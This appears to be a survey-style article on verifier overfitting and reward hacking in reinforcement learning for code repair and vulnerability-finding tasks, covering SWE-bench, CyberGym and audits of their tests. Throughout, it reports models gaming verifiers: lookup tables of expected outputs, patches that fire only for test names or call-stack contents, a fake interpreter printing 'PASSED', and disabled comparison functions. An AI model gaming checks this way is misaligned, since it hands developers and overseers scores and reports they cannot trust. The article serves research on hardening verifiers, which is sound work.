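# Verifier overfitting in reinforcement learning for code and security tasks

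## Verifiers, rewards and what it means to overfit them

Verifier overfitting is a failure in the training of AI models that write code or look for security flaws. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic check (the verifier) determines whether the attempt succeeded, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. The verifier may be a test suite, which runs the new code and compares its behaviour with what the developers expect, or a crash detector built into the program under attack. Either way, it covers only part of what the developers want, so a model can raise its score without becoming correspondingly better at repairing or breaking unfamiliar code.

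Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the policy at one task, often dozens of steps of reading files, editing them and running commands. The *verifier* automatically checks the attempt and sets the *reward*, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to the recipe for Tülu 3, an open language model. These rewards are appealing because they take little compute and need no human annotator, and because many researchers assumed that a model could hardly cheat a compiler or a test suite.

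### From a bug report to a training environment

Most coding environments come from the history of public software projects. A user files an *issue* to report a bug or ask for a feature, and a developer answers with a *pull request*, a set of changes that the maintainers may merge. To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They split each into a test patch and a *reference fix*, the accepted human repair, which many papers call the gold patch. The policy receives the issue text and a snapshot of the repository from just before the repair, and has to write its own patch.

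Jimenez and colleagues chose which tests count by running the suite before and after applying the reference fix. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the broken snapshot and pass on the repaired one, so they show whether a patch fixes the bug. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both times and show whether a patch breaks something else. Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test and a median of 51 further tests that check existing behaviour. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), an attempt fails if a single test in either group fails. The evaluation does not compare the policy's patch with the reference fix line by line, so any patch that passes the tests counts as a solution, even though the codebases average 438,000 lines.

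During training, a policy attempts tasks many times in a sandbox. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a simple setup with about 280 SWE-bench tasks. The policy runs shell commands in an isolated container with no network access, reads the command output and test logs, and earns a reward of 1 if the test suite passes. Larger pipelines build and vet their own tasks. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team require each verifier to fail on the buggy repository and pass on the repaired one, and an agent reworks any verifier that fails either condition. The technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) adds eight reruns to remove tests whose results change by chance. These checks show that a verifier runs and can distinguish one broken version from one repaired version, but not that its tests match the issue, a gap the Qwen Team acknowledge.

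In a security task, the policy writes an attack instead of a repair. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, assembled 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs open-source programs on random inputs and reports the ones that crash them. The policy receives the code from before the repair and a short description of the flaw, and must produce a *proof of concept* (PoC), an input that triggers that vulnerability. The verifier relies on a *sanitizer*, a tool that detects memory errors at run time. The compiler inserts checks around risky operations, and a violation halts the program with an error report. CyberGym then applies a *differential check*, which accepts an input if it crashes the vulnerable version of the program and not the fixed one. The reference fix is therefore part of the verifier, whereas in a repair task it only calibrates the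 tests. *MiMo-V2.6* trains on the same kind of task but compares the type and location of the crash with the original report, because an incomplete fix can make the differential check give the wrong verdict.

### Learning from a pass or a fail

The policy attempts each task several times, commonly six or eight, and the verifier marks every attempt. The training algorithm compares each mark with the group's average, then adjusts the policy to make the choices in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable. When all attempts pass, or all fail, the policy learns nothing from that group. The policy never sees the reference fix or an explanation of why an attempt failed, so everything it learns about the task during this stage comes from the marks. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the procedure amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

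### Three programs, one reward

Suppose the task is to write a function that adds up the decimal digits of a whole number, and the policy can read the three tests that set its reward. The tests check that 7 gives 7, 42 gives 6, and 305 gives 8. Three rollouts produce three programs. The first splits the number into digits and adds them. The second returns the remainder after division by 9, which equals the digit sum whenever the digit sum is below 9. The third is a lookup table that returns 7 for 7, 6 for 42, 8 for 305, and 0 for anything else.

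| Program | Input 7 | Input 42 | Input 305 | Reward | Input 58 | Correct answers for inputs 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the digits | 7 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 13 | 100 |
| Remainder after division by 9 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 45 |
| Lookup table | 7 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

All three programs earn the same reward, so they get the same credit in the update. A fourth test with input 58 would catch both wrong programs, but a policy that can read the new test can add a fourth line to its table. Hiding the tests makes the table impractical, but catches the remainder formula only if one of the hidden inputs has digits that add up to 9 or more.

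Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a general form of the point. They consider the complete log of a training run, including every prompt, sampled answer and verdict, and even the policy's internal parameters. The log has the same statistical distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, because correctness affects the run only through the verdicts. No monitor that relies on the log alone can distinguish the two cases, and collecting more verdicts from the same verifier does not help. The theorem assumes that there is no other source of information about correctness. But a programmer who reads the lookup table spots the problem immediately, using knowledge of digit sums that the verdicts do not contain.

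Models do produce lookup tables in practice. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule such as "a train with a red car goes east". The verifier checked only whether the rule labelled the listed trains correctly. Some models replied with a list of the eastbound trains, or with a list written as a rule about particular numbered cars. To detect these, the researchers renamed every train and car but kept colours and other attributes the same, which breaks a list but not a genuine rule. The GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which had verifier-based training, produced such lists, while the GPT-4 family and Ministral, which had not, produced none. The lists were concentrated in hard problems, with 40 in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. These model families differ in more than their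 training rewards, but the same group also trained two copies of one model, changing only the verifier, and list-writing increased only under the lax one.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, read 700 competitive programming rollouts from a model trained by reinforcement learning. In 56 of them the model hard-coded sample inputs and outputs, and in four more it printed a constant or a similarly empty guess. Of those 60 programs, 59 failed the benchmark's hidden tests. The one that passed contained a correct general algorithm alongside the hard-coded samples. These shortcuts therefore added almost nothing to the model's benchmark score.

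### Four ideas that people run together

A *false positive* is a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. The term applies regardless of who wrote the program or why, so the remainder formula and the lookup table are both false positives. (A *false negative* is a correct solution that the verifier rejects, for instance because a test requires wording that the issue never mentioned.) Many false positives involve no trickery. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, alongside an extended suite with about 105 tests per exercise. The wrong programs that passed the small suite looked like honest attempts, and the models were already producing the same wrong outputs before any reinforcement learning.

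*Reward hacking* describes behaviour in which the policy earns reward without doing the intended task. The lookup table is an example, but the remainder formula is not, because it does attempt the digit sum, though incorrectly. Known methods include changing or deleting tests, special-casing their inputs, and exiting early with a success code (Gui, 2026, *Coding or Cheating?*). Hacking can also produce a good patch. *MiMo-V2.6* records a rollout in which the policy was supposed to repair a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool, but instead installed a newer release and read its source. A fix copied that way may be correct, in which case the verifier made no error about the patch.

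Papers use these terms differently. The Qwen Team treat reward hacking as a special case of the false positive, Moya and colleagues call every accepted wrong answer a hack, and *One to More, More to One* (2026) reserves the term "verifier exploitation" for changing or bypassing the tests, the test harness or the state of the machine. Defining hacking by behaviour separates honest mistakes from copied correct fixes. The two need different remedies, because better tests catch the mistakes but not the copied fixes.

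*Contamination* is the presence of evaluation tasks or their answers in a model's training data. If the digit-sum exercise and its solution appeared in that data, the policy may write the correct program from memory. The verifier rightly accepts the program, and the rollout contains no suspicious step. Gui counts this kind of recall as honest work, while noting that a frontier model may have memorised an entire project's source. But the score no longer measures whether the model can solve a problem it has not seen. Wu and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing about 202,000 training prompts with the problems in their benchmark, and found that no prompt shared more than 7% of any problem's 13-token sequences. This rules out copied problem statements, but not material memorised by the models that generated the training data.

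*Verifier overfitting* is an improvement in a policy's scores on the training verifier and tasks that does not carry over to independent checks or unseen code. Because it is a change in scores, one lookup table that the verifier accepts does not establish it, and neither does a poor result on unfamiliar code. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) uses "test overfitting" for a different problem, in which one piece of code passes the tests its author could observe but misses other important cases, which can happen in a single session with no training.

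A policy can overfit even when the verifier is strict. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a policy trained with Dafny, a programming language whose verifier proves that code meets its written specification. The reward on held-out tasks rose sharply to a peak of 0.581 at step 430, but later in the run a gap opened between it and the higher training reward. The same kind of check scored both sets of tasks, so the policy had learned something about the training tasks that did not transfer. By the end of the run, it had gone through those tasks about 13 times.

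Zhang's experiment shows the converse, that a leaky verifier can do little harm to ability. Zhang trained copies of a small model with either the weak tests or the larger suite as the reward. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, yet after 400 steps the two versions differed by only 0.20 points on held-out tasks. The reward given for wrong programs stayed flat throughout, so the leak raised the reward curve without making it steeper. The result doesn't establish what would happen with much larger models or longer runs, and Zhang doesn't claim that it does.

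### Three distances

Whether a gain carries over depends on how far the evaluation is from the training conditions. The closest evaluation uses the same task with different tests. *Hidden tests*, in the strict sense, are tests for the same task that neither the policy nor its reward ever uses. Many authors, Gui among them, also call a suite hidden when the policy cannot read it but its results still determine the reward. Such a suite prevents the policy from passing with a lookup table of expected outputs, but it is not an independent check because the policy has been learning from its results.

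Fresh tests on the same task expose the lookup table and, with suitable inputs, the remainder formula. They miss a copied or remembered fix, since a correct fix passes any fair test. Detecting one requires a different task, preferably from a different project. A *held-out repository* is a code project that supplied no training tasks. A policy may have learned a training project's layout, its testing style or the places where its bugs cluster, none of which helps in other projects. Jimenez and colleagues kept the two sets separate from the start, with no overlap between the 37 repositories behind their own training data and the 12 in the benchmark.

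A *temporal holdout* guards against memorization by using only tasks that became public after the model's training data ended, so their published solutions cannot be in that data. Wang and colleagues added 139 more recent vulnerabilities to CyberGym partly for this reason, and saw no strong effect of contamination. The set stops being a holdout for later models that train on its tasks. A *private holdout*, whose tasks and answers its owners never publish, avoids this problem, but outsiders cannot inspect it. A recent task can still closely resemble the training data, as when an issue was filed last week in a repository used for training.

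The useful measure at any distance from the training tasks is the *held-out gain*, the score on held-out tasks after training minus the score before it. Unfamiliar repositories may be harder, so a low score there is hard to interpret without the policy's starting score. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, a curated subset of SWE-bench. They took training data from 230 issues and held out 270, of which 180 came from repositories that also supplied training tasks and 90 from repositories that supplied none. The share of held-out issues solved at the first attempt rose from 31.9% to 43.0%, a held-out gain of 11.1 percentage points. Because of the overlap in repositories, and because the failure analysis that shaped the training method had included all 270 issues, Mohsin and colleagues present the gain as a result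 on held-out issues within a benchmark they had used for development. They use other benchmarks to test transfer.

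## Test suites that accept wrong code

A test runs a program on a few chosen inputs and checks a few chosen outputs, but the program may later receive any input. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026), an automated audit of coding benchmarks, describes this gap with three sets of behaviour: T is what the tests check, P is what the task description requires, and G is everything the reference fix does. In a well-formed task, T lies inside P, and P lies inside G. A patch that passes the suite is correct on T but can be wrong anywhere else in P. In the digit-sum exercise, the input 58 was in P but outside T. The part of G outside P holds incidental choices, such as the exact wording of an error message. Another correct patch may make these choices differently, so tests that check them can reject correct work.

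Tests taken from pull requests leave much of P unchecked, because maintainers add them to confirm that one patch works, not to sort right from wrong among thousands of others. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coverage gaps, where no test runs the affected lines, from semantic blind spots, where a test runs them but checks too little about the result. One blind spot is in a task from Django, a Python web framework, that changes how Django passes a database password to another program. The reference fix converts the password to text, because the receiving function accepts only text. The original test tries only the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five submitted patches left out the conversion and passed, but all of them fail once a test supplies a number. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords, so a strict reader might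 put them outside P. Judgements of that kind account for much of the spread in the measurements below.

Wrong patches can also pass because of how SWE-bench runs its tests and reads the results. It runs only the test files that the original pull request modified, although a patch can break behaviour that other files test. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) ran the rest of the developers' tests on patches from three coding agents, and 7.8% of the patches that had passed now failed. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the script that reads the test log could mistake a message for the name of a test when the two were on separate lines. Correcting the script exposed 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified that the benchmark had wrongly marked as passes.

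### Counting patches that should have failed

Wang, Pradel and Liu also looked for wrong patches that the developers' full suite would miss. They had a model write tests that pass with the agent's patch and fail with the reference fix, or the reverse. They found such tests for 29.6% of the passing patches. They then read 77 of the differing patches and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong, which extrapolates to about 11% of all passing patches. The rest included valid alternatives and patches for issues too vague to judge, so a patch that behaves differently from the reference fix is suspect but not necessarily wrong.

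The number of inadequate test suites a study finds depends on how thoroughly it searches. In 2025, *UTBoost* found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. A year later, *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests of 50.2% of the same tasks. It first has a model write tests for lines that the fix affects but the existing tests skip. It then has a model write mutants, which are plausible but wrong versions of the reference fix, and adds a test to catch each mutant that passes. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches (19.78%) from the top 30 systems on the leaderboard, and the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor described in a later section, needed strengthening about as often, so harder tasks do not appear to have better tests.

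Both methods strengthen the test suite in advance, without reference to the patch being judged. Yao and colleagues instead audit each passing patch separately. An agent lists the requirements in the task description, looks for ones that the patch may violate, and writes tests for them. It keeps a test only if the reference fix passes it and the patch fails it. A second agent, judging by the description alone, discards tests for behaviour that was not requested. The procedure refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches by frontier models (34.4%) and lowered the overall solve rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

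The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, 43.5% on DeepSWE and 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, though the last figure rests on 28 attempts at two tasks. Engineers wrote the tests for DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones. The tasks in these two benchmarks are also longer, which plausibly gives a patch more requirements to miss. One DeepSWE task calls for compressed snapshots, but its test checks only that one snapshot is smaller than another. A model's patch truncated the compressed data until it passed this check, leaving a file that no program could decompress.

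The 7.6% figure for SWE-bench Verified is well below the 19.78% from *SWE-ABS*. One study graded submissions from 30 leaderboard systems and the other from a single GPT-5.6 model, and they applied different standards. When Yao and colleagues ran *SWE-ABS* on three newer benchmarks, their own audits upheld only about half of its rejections.

### Attacking the tests on purpose

The counts so far cover mistakes that models made while trying to solve the task. A developer who plans to train on a task also needs to know whether its tests would accept a patch that a model made wrong on purpose. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measures this on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 22 from the astronomy library Astropy and 27 from Django. The audit first appeared in June 2026, and a November revision expanded it.

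For each task, an attacker model receives the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, labeled as the answer it must not give. It writes up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then uses the benchmark's own harness to test the patches in which the attacker has enough confidence. The first attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, produced 127 patches for the audit, and 25 of them passed, across 14 tasks.

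Some of those 25 patches were correct. Rajan first compares the changed lines of each patch with the reference fix, ignoring spacing and comments, and five of the 25 were copies. For the rest, another model writes a probe, a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks which of them the issue describes. The probe runs twice on the reference fix, to exclude inputs whose results vary by chance, and then once on each candidate. Of the remaining 20 patches, two matched the fix on every input and 18 did not. That left 11 tasks, or 22.4%, that accept a patch with different behaviour. Without the comparison the figure would have been 28.6%, because three tasks had accepted only the reference fix.

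| Attacker | Tasks with any passing patch (of 49) | Tasks where a passing patch differs from the fix | Tasks where it differs on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, sees part of the fix | 14 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, sees part of the fix (mean of three runs) | 32 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, does not see the fix (mean of three runs) | 24 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

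Every row of the table uses the same tests, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It also depends on the number of runs. Each of the three runs in the second row found a differing patch on 28 or 29 tasks, but together they found one on 35. Rajan therefore recommends that anyone who reports such a rate name the attacker and repeat the runs.

None of the rows reproduces a training run. The third row comes closest because a policy does not see the reference fix either, but that attacker still reads the fail-to-pass tests, which SWE-bench withholds. A policy in training, however, gets many more attempts at each task. The honest fix was often the easy one for the attacker without the excerpt. Of its 91 passing patches, 28 were the reference fix itself, and it named one of them "minimal true fix". It may have written some of these from memory, since the benchmark and its answers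 have been public for years.

The most blatant wrong patches fit the test instead of fixing the problem. One Django patch returns the fixed bytes "memoryview" for every input of a certain type, because the test uses that word. Another sets the database's security options only when the certificate file has the name used in the test. An Astropy patch inspects the call stack and applies the fix only when it finds the names of two test functions there. Other wrong patches are simply incomplete, such as one that decodes binary data as text and crashes on the data that the issue is about.

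A few patches differ from the reference fix without being clearly wrong. One Django patch handles an empty list, as the issue asks, while the reference handles any empty collection. Rajan read the first attacker's patches and counted 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%) as accepting a real hack.

It is harder to show that these weaknesses raise scores. One Sonnet 5.5 run hacked 28 SWE-bench tasks. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, models solved those tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same human-rated difficulty. Most of that gap no longer counts as evidence once the comparison accounts for whether the attacker could pass a task at all, since easy tasks are easy both to solve and to cheat. Rajan pooled the three runs and still found a modest, statistically significant effect (p = 0.014).

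### Wrong fixes among rewarded rollouts

Released training data shows what tests have already rewarded, not just what an attack could get past them. SWE-smith, a collection of tasks made by planting bugs in existing projects, comes with 5,016 rollouts that its developers used to fine-tune an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. They kept a rollout only if its patch passed the tests. The model learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but the tests acted as a reward because they determined which rollouts it imitated.

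For each task in 12 repositories, Rajan probed one rewarded patch that was not identical to the reference fix. Of the 873 patches with a clear result, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the fix on at least one input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those 169 against the issue, both patches and the probe results. It classified 60 as wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873), 91 as harmless differences and 18 as unclear. Many of the harmless differences were in ordering or formatting, and in 15 the rewarded patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did.

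One wrong fix skips the only path the test examines. Another identifies the test's random seeds and returns answers from a table. A third removes the encryption and signature checks from a login service, which creates a security hole but still earns reward because the patch passes the tests.

The 6.9% depends on several choices. No person labelled any case. A second model, working without the first one's verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and called 32 others wrong, so the share is 6.4% if both reviewers must call a case wrong and 10.5% if either is enough. Models from a single family wrote the probes and all the reviews. The 12 repositories are not a random sample of SWE-smith's 123, and a probe with a dozen inputs can miss a difference. The same procedure gave 5.4% on rollouts from another public training set, R2E-Gym. A stricter review of 384 rewarded rollouts from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces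 gave 2.3%. Rajan makes no claim about whether a few per cent of wrong rewards harms the trained model, which a later section discusses.

Rajan confirmed 12 of 1,344 passing patches from the DeepSWE leaderboard as wrong, or 0.9%, whereas Yao and colleagues refuted 43.5% of passing attempts in *TestJack*. But 542 of Rajan's patches, about 40%, behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. That is close to the *TestJack* rate, so much of the disagreement probably comes from deciding which differences count as errors. *TestJack* requires one reviewing agent to accept the refuting test, while Rajan requires two separate models to call the patch wrong, which left 47 patches. A stricter review then confirmed 12 of these and could not settle 15. The studies also used different sets of models and attempts. Rajan presents the 12 as a lower bound, and the gap between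 0.9% and 43.5% gives a fair idea of how uncertain the true figure is.

### Tests that reject correct work

Test suites also produce false negatives, rejecting correct code and making models look weaker on a benchmark than they are. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. OpenAI picked these tasks because models failed them, so that percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500.

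The tests require one particular implementation in 35.5% of the audited tasks. One task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is to produce diagrams that show type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails before any check runs. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests cover features that the description leaves out. The pull request behind one SymPy task fixed three bugs in a function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

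Faults like these favour a model that remembers the original fix, because a strict test can reject a sound solution written independently. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter that the issue does not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes while working on the task.

Human screening had already removed many SWE-bench tasks with faulty tests. According to Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, the 93 developers who screened 1,699 tasks to build SWE-bench Verified flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, where it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Its automated review, with a researcher making the final decision, marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as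 broken, and a panel of engineers marked 249. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the automated review in 4.1%.

Verifiers written by models tend to be too strict. In *Veritas*, a model writes a verifier from the task description and the starting environment, without the reference solution or the official tests. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, its verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, whereas official verifiers more often accepted wrong work. Extra information can make this worse. Zhang and colleagues gave the model a library of domain rules, along with instructions to judge outcomes and keep each check as loose as possible. On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, removing those instructions cut agreement with the official verdicts from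 0.787 to 0.250, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, because the model added more checks that rejected correct work.

### Repairing the tests

A useful new test has to pass on the reference fix and fail on the wrong patch. Rajan had a model write tests against known exploits, then ran each one on the reference fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. One asserted that Django's `escape` function decodes special characters, but the function encodes them. Others had a wrong import path or passed the same argument twice. Any of the failing tests would have denied reward to the reference fix if added to a training verifier.

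A model then judged whether each remaining test would block its exploit. Of its positive verdicts, 42 could be checked by running the tests, and 16 of those were wrong because the test passed on both the wrong patch and the right one. In a run without the check on the reference fix, the judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The November revision runs each test on both patches and accepts it only if it fails on the wrong one and passes on the right one. Under that rule, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes found in the SWE-smith data. For the other 34, the model wrote no test that met both conditions.

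Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, used two automated audits to flag tasks for review and left the decisions to engineers. One audit compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference fix. The other examined the failures of four strong agent setups and attributed each to the model or the task. Together they flagged 200 of the 731 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours resolving the flags and rewriting instructions. If a hidden test checked a behaviour that the reference fix added, the instructions had to describe that behaviour without revealing how the fix worked. To validate each rewrite, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the fix had to solve the task from the new text. The team kept 642 tasks, repaired 391 of those and discarded 89.

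| Defect | Effect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading script or container decides the score | Correct patches fail | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions never state | Correct patches fail | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Correct patches fail | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the tests or the solution | The task becomes too easy | 18 | 4 |
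| Tests miss part of the change | Incomplete patches pass | 1 | 33 |
| Other | Varies | 15 | 6 |

Nearly all the repairs, 357 of 391, therefore address the rejection of correct work. The engineers had a policy of not writing new tests, and they discarded tasks whose tests they found too weak. One repaired task, a scan of installed macOS applications, shows how much a repair can change a score. Its hidden test requires the name "Sample", but the original instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". No setup solved the task before the repair, and all five that Dan and colleagues checked solved it afterwards. On the repaired set, the best system solves 99.4% of tasks.

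The repaired benchmark still accepts wrong patches. Rajan attacked 100 of its tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5, making one attempt per task without the tests and one with them, and confirmed hacks on 23. Rajan counted a hack only if the patch failed an additional test that the reference fix passes. On another 35 tasks, patches passed the benchmark's tests, but the additional tests could not determine whether they were hacks. One hack rewrites search queries using a 16-entry table of the tested queries, and another implements a security option that blocks only the two arguments in the test. Such weaknesses would be expected after a repair that added a single assertion to the tests.

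Dan and colleagues did fix a different flaw. The original harness ran the tests in the same sandbox the agent had just used, so an agent that replaced the Python interpreter with a script printing "PASSED" scored a success without editing any source file. The new version copies only the patch into a clean container and grades it there. A patch that contains a forgery, such as a fake copy of a missing library, can still pass, and the team checks for those separately.

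Experts working at this pace cannot repair the thousands of environments in a training run. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates the repairs. The system also moves grading into a separate sandbox and copies in only the files that the task should produce. A model that can read the verifier then looks for a way to earn the reward without doing the task. Another model proposes a repair, and the search begins again on the repaired version.

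In a task based on an Astropy bug, the attacker first disabled the library function that compares numbers. The first repair added a new comparison function, but the attacker overwrote that too, so the next repair moved the comparisons into the test itself. Later attacks fabricated answers for the tested cases or ended the run early.

A stricter verifier may also reject legitimate solutions, so each repair must pass three checks. A reviewer model confirms that the repair has not weakened the task, known good solutions must still pass, and a fresh model must be able to solve the task from the original instructions. The third check caught a repair that left out a file needed by a new solution, even though all 11 stored solutions had passed.

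Zeng and colleagues measured the result on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, a comparatively weak model, did the hardening, and Claude Opus 5, a stronger one, then tried to cheat. Opus 5's cheating success rate per attempt fell from 69.9% to 30.1% with the separate sandbox alone, and to 12.1% after all the repairs. Its honest solve rate changed little, from 93.1% to 91.2%. When Opus 5 could read the verifier's source, cheating still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts, down from 99.3%. Dropping the three gates lowered that to 57.5%, but also lowered the honest solve rate to 71.2%.

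## Security checks that accept the wrong bug

The verifier in a vulnerability task usually checks only whether the program crashed, not which bug caused the crash. Complex C and C++ projects have dozens of reachable crashes, according to *MiMo-V2.6*, so a policy trying to trigger one bug may trigger another. *RECEIPT* (2026) describes a similar problem in web applications, where a coding agent could satisfy a verifier by planting a flaw and then reporting it.

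### The differential check

CyberGym's safeguard is the differential check. Let V(p) be 1 if input p crashes the vulnerable version and 0 if it does not, and let F(p) be the same for the fixed version. The score is

S(p) = V(p) × (1 − F(p))

The reasoning is that if an input crashes the program before the fix but not after it, the crash must have come from the bug the fix removed. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this two-sided test in *CyberFactory* to validate training tasks and to score their trained model. They write that it rules out inputs that crash for incidental reasons.

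That holds only if the repair is the one difference between the two versions. When the snapshots are several commits apart, the fixed version may also repair an unrelated bug, and a PoC for that bug then passes. The repair must also be complete, because a correct PoC can crash both versions and score 0 if part of the bug remains. *PoCo* (2025) describes a system that writes PoCs for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). It lists the same two risks for its patch-based check, although a manual review of its results found neither.

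Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, found both errors in CyberGym. In one task, the intended bug is a buffer overflow in the code that HarfBuzz, a text layout library, uses to read one kind of font table. The language model GLM-5.3 submitted a file that contains no table of that kind. The file crashed the vulnerable version in a different parser, which used an index without checking it, so V(p) was 1. HarfBuzz's developers had fixed that bug in a separate commit that happened to fall between the two snapshots, so the fixed version did not crash, F(p) was 0, and the PoC passed. The bug GLM-5.3 triggered was real, but the patch that defines the task does not touch that parser.

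The opposite error occurred in rawspeed, a library that decodes camera images. Its decoder could read past the end of a row of pixels. The patch added the missing check to the branch that handles red and blue pixels but not to the one for green pixels. GLM-5.3's PoC crashed the vulnerable version at the right place, but it also crashed the fixed version in the same function, so it scored 0. A later commit applied the check to both branches.

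### Auditing CyberGym

Ding and Wu looked for such problems across all 1,507 CyberGym tasks. They treated the bug behind each task's original crash report as the intended one, then checked whether the description, the patch and the two program versions agreed with it. A DeepSeek model examined every task twice, and experts settled the 107 tasks on which the two rounds differed. They found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks, or 22.4%.

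| Inconsistency | Tasks | Possible effect when the policy sees only the description and the vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed version still contains part of the intended bug | 178 | A correct PoC fails |
| The description also fits a different bug that the fix leaves in place | 27 | A PoC that follows the description fails |
| The description and the patch both point to a different bug | 110 | A PoC for the different bug passes |
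| The description contains wrong details | 14 | The policy searches in the wrong place |
| The patch belongs to an unrelated change | 9 | None |

GLM-5.3 passed 90.0% of the tasks with consistent materials, 71.7% of those in the first two rows and 63.6% of those in the third row. The groups may also differ in difficulty, which Ding and Wu did not control for. They based their labels mostly on reading source code, not on running inputs. In a blind review of 90 tasks on which the two rounds had agreed, they overturned two labels, both of which had wrongly marked a task as inconsistent.

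An inconsistent task can still receive a correct PoC, and a consistent one can receive a wrong PoC, as in HarfBuzz. Ding and Wu therefore also examined what GLM-5.3 submitted in one complete run. They defined a stricter score,

S_strict(p) = S(p) × H(p)

where H(p) is 1 if the input triggers the intended bug in the vulnerable version. To estimate H, they first set aside inputs that crashed the program without a usable sanitizer report. They then compared each remaining crash with the original report. If the input had passed the differential check and its crash had the same error type and the same top three project functions on the *call stack*, the list of functions active at the moment of the crash, they counted it as the intended bug. A model reviewed nearly all the other cases by tracing each crash back to its cause in the source code.

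Of the 1,286 inputs that passed the differential check, 1,187 triggered the intended bug, 89 triggered another one and 10 gave too little evidence to decide. Requiring the intended bug lowered GLM-5.3's pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%. Of the 89 inputs that triggered another bug, 39 came from tasks with consistent materials, so repairing descriptions and patches would not remove them. False negatives appear rarer. Of the 149 inputs that crashed both versions, only 20 seem to have triggered the intended bug, and even in those cases the second crash may have had a different cause.

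No person independently checked most of these verdicts, and Ding and Wu report no error rate for them. Some of the 89 may also be fair answers. GLM-5.3 saw the description but not the crash report. Where the description and patch pointed to a different bug, 28 of its 70 passing inputs triggered an unintended bug. A benchmark that accepts any bug matching its description would count more of these as successes.

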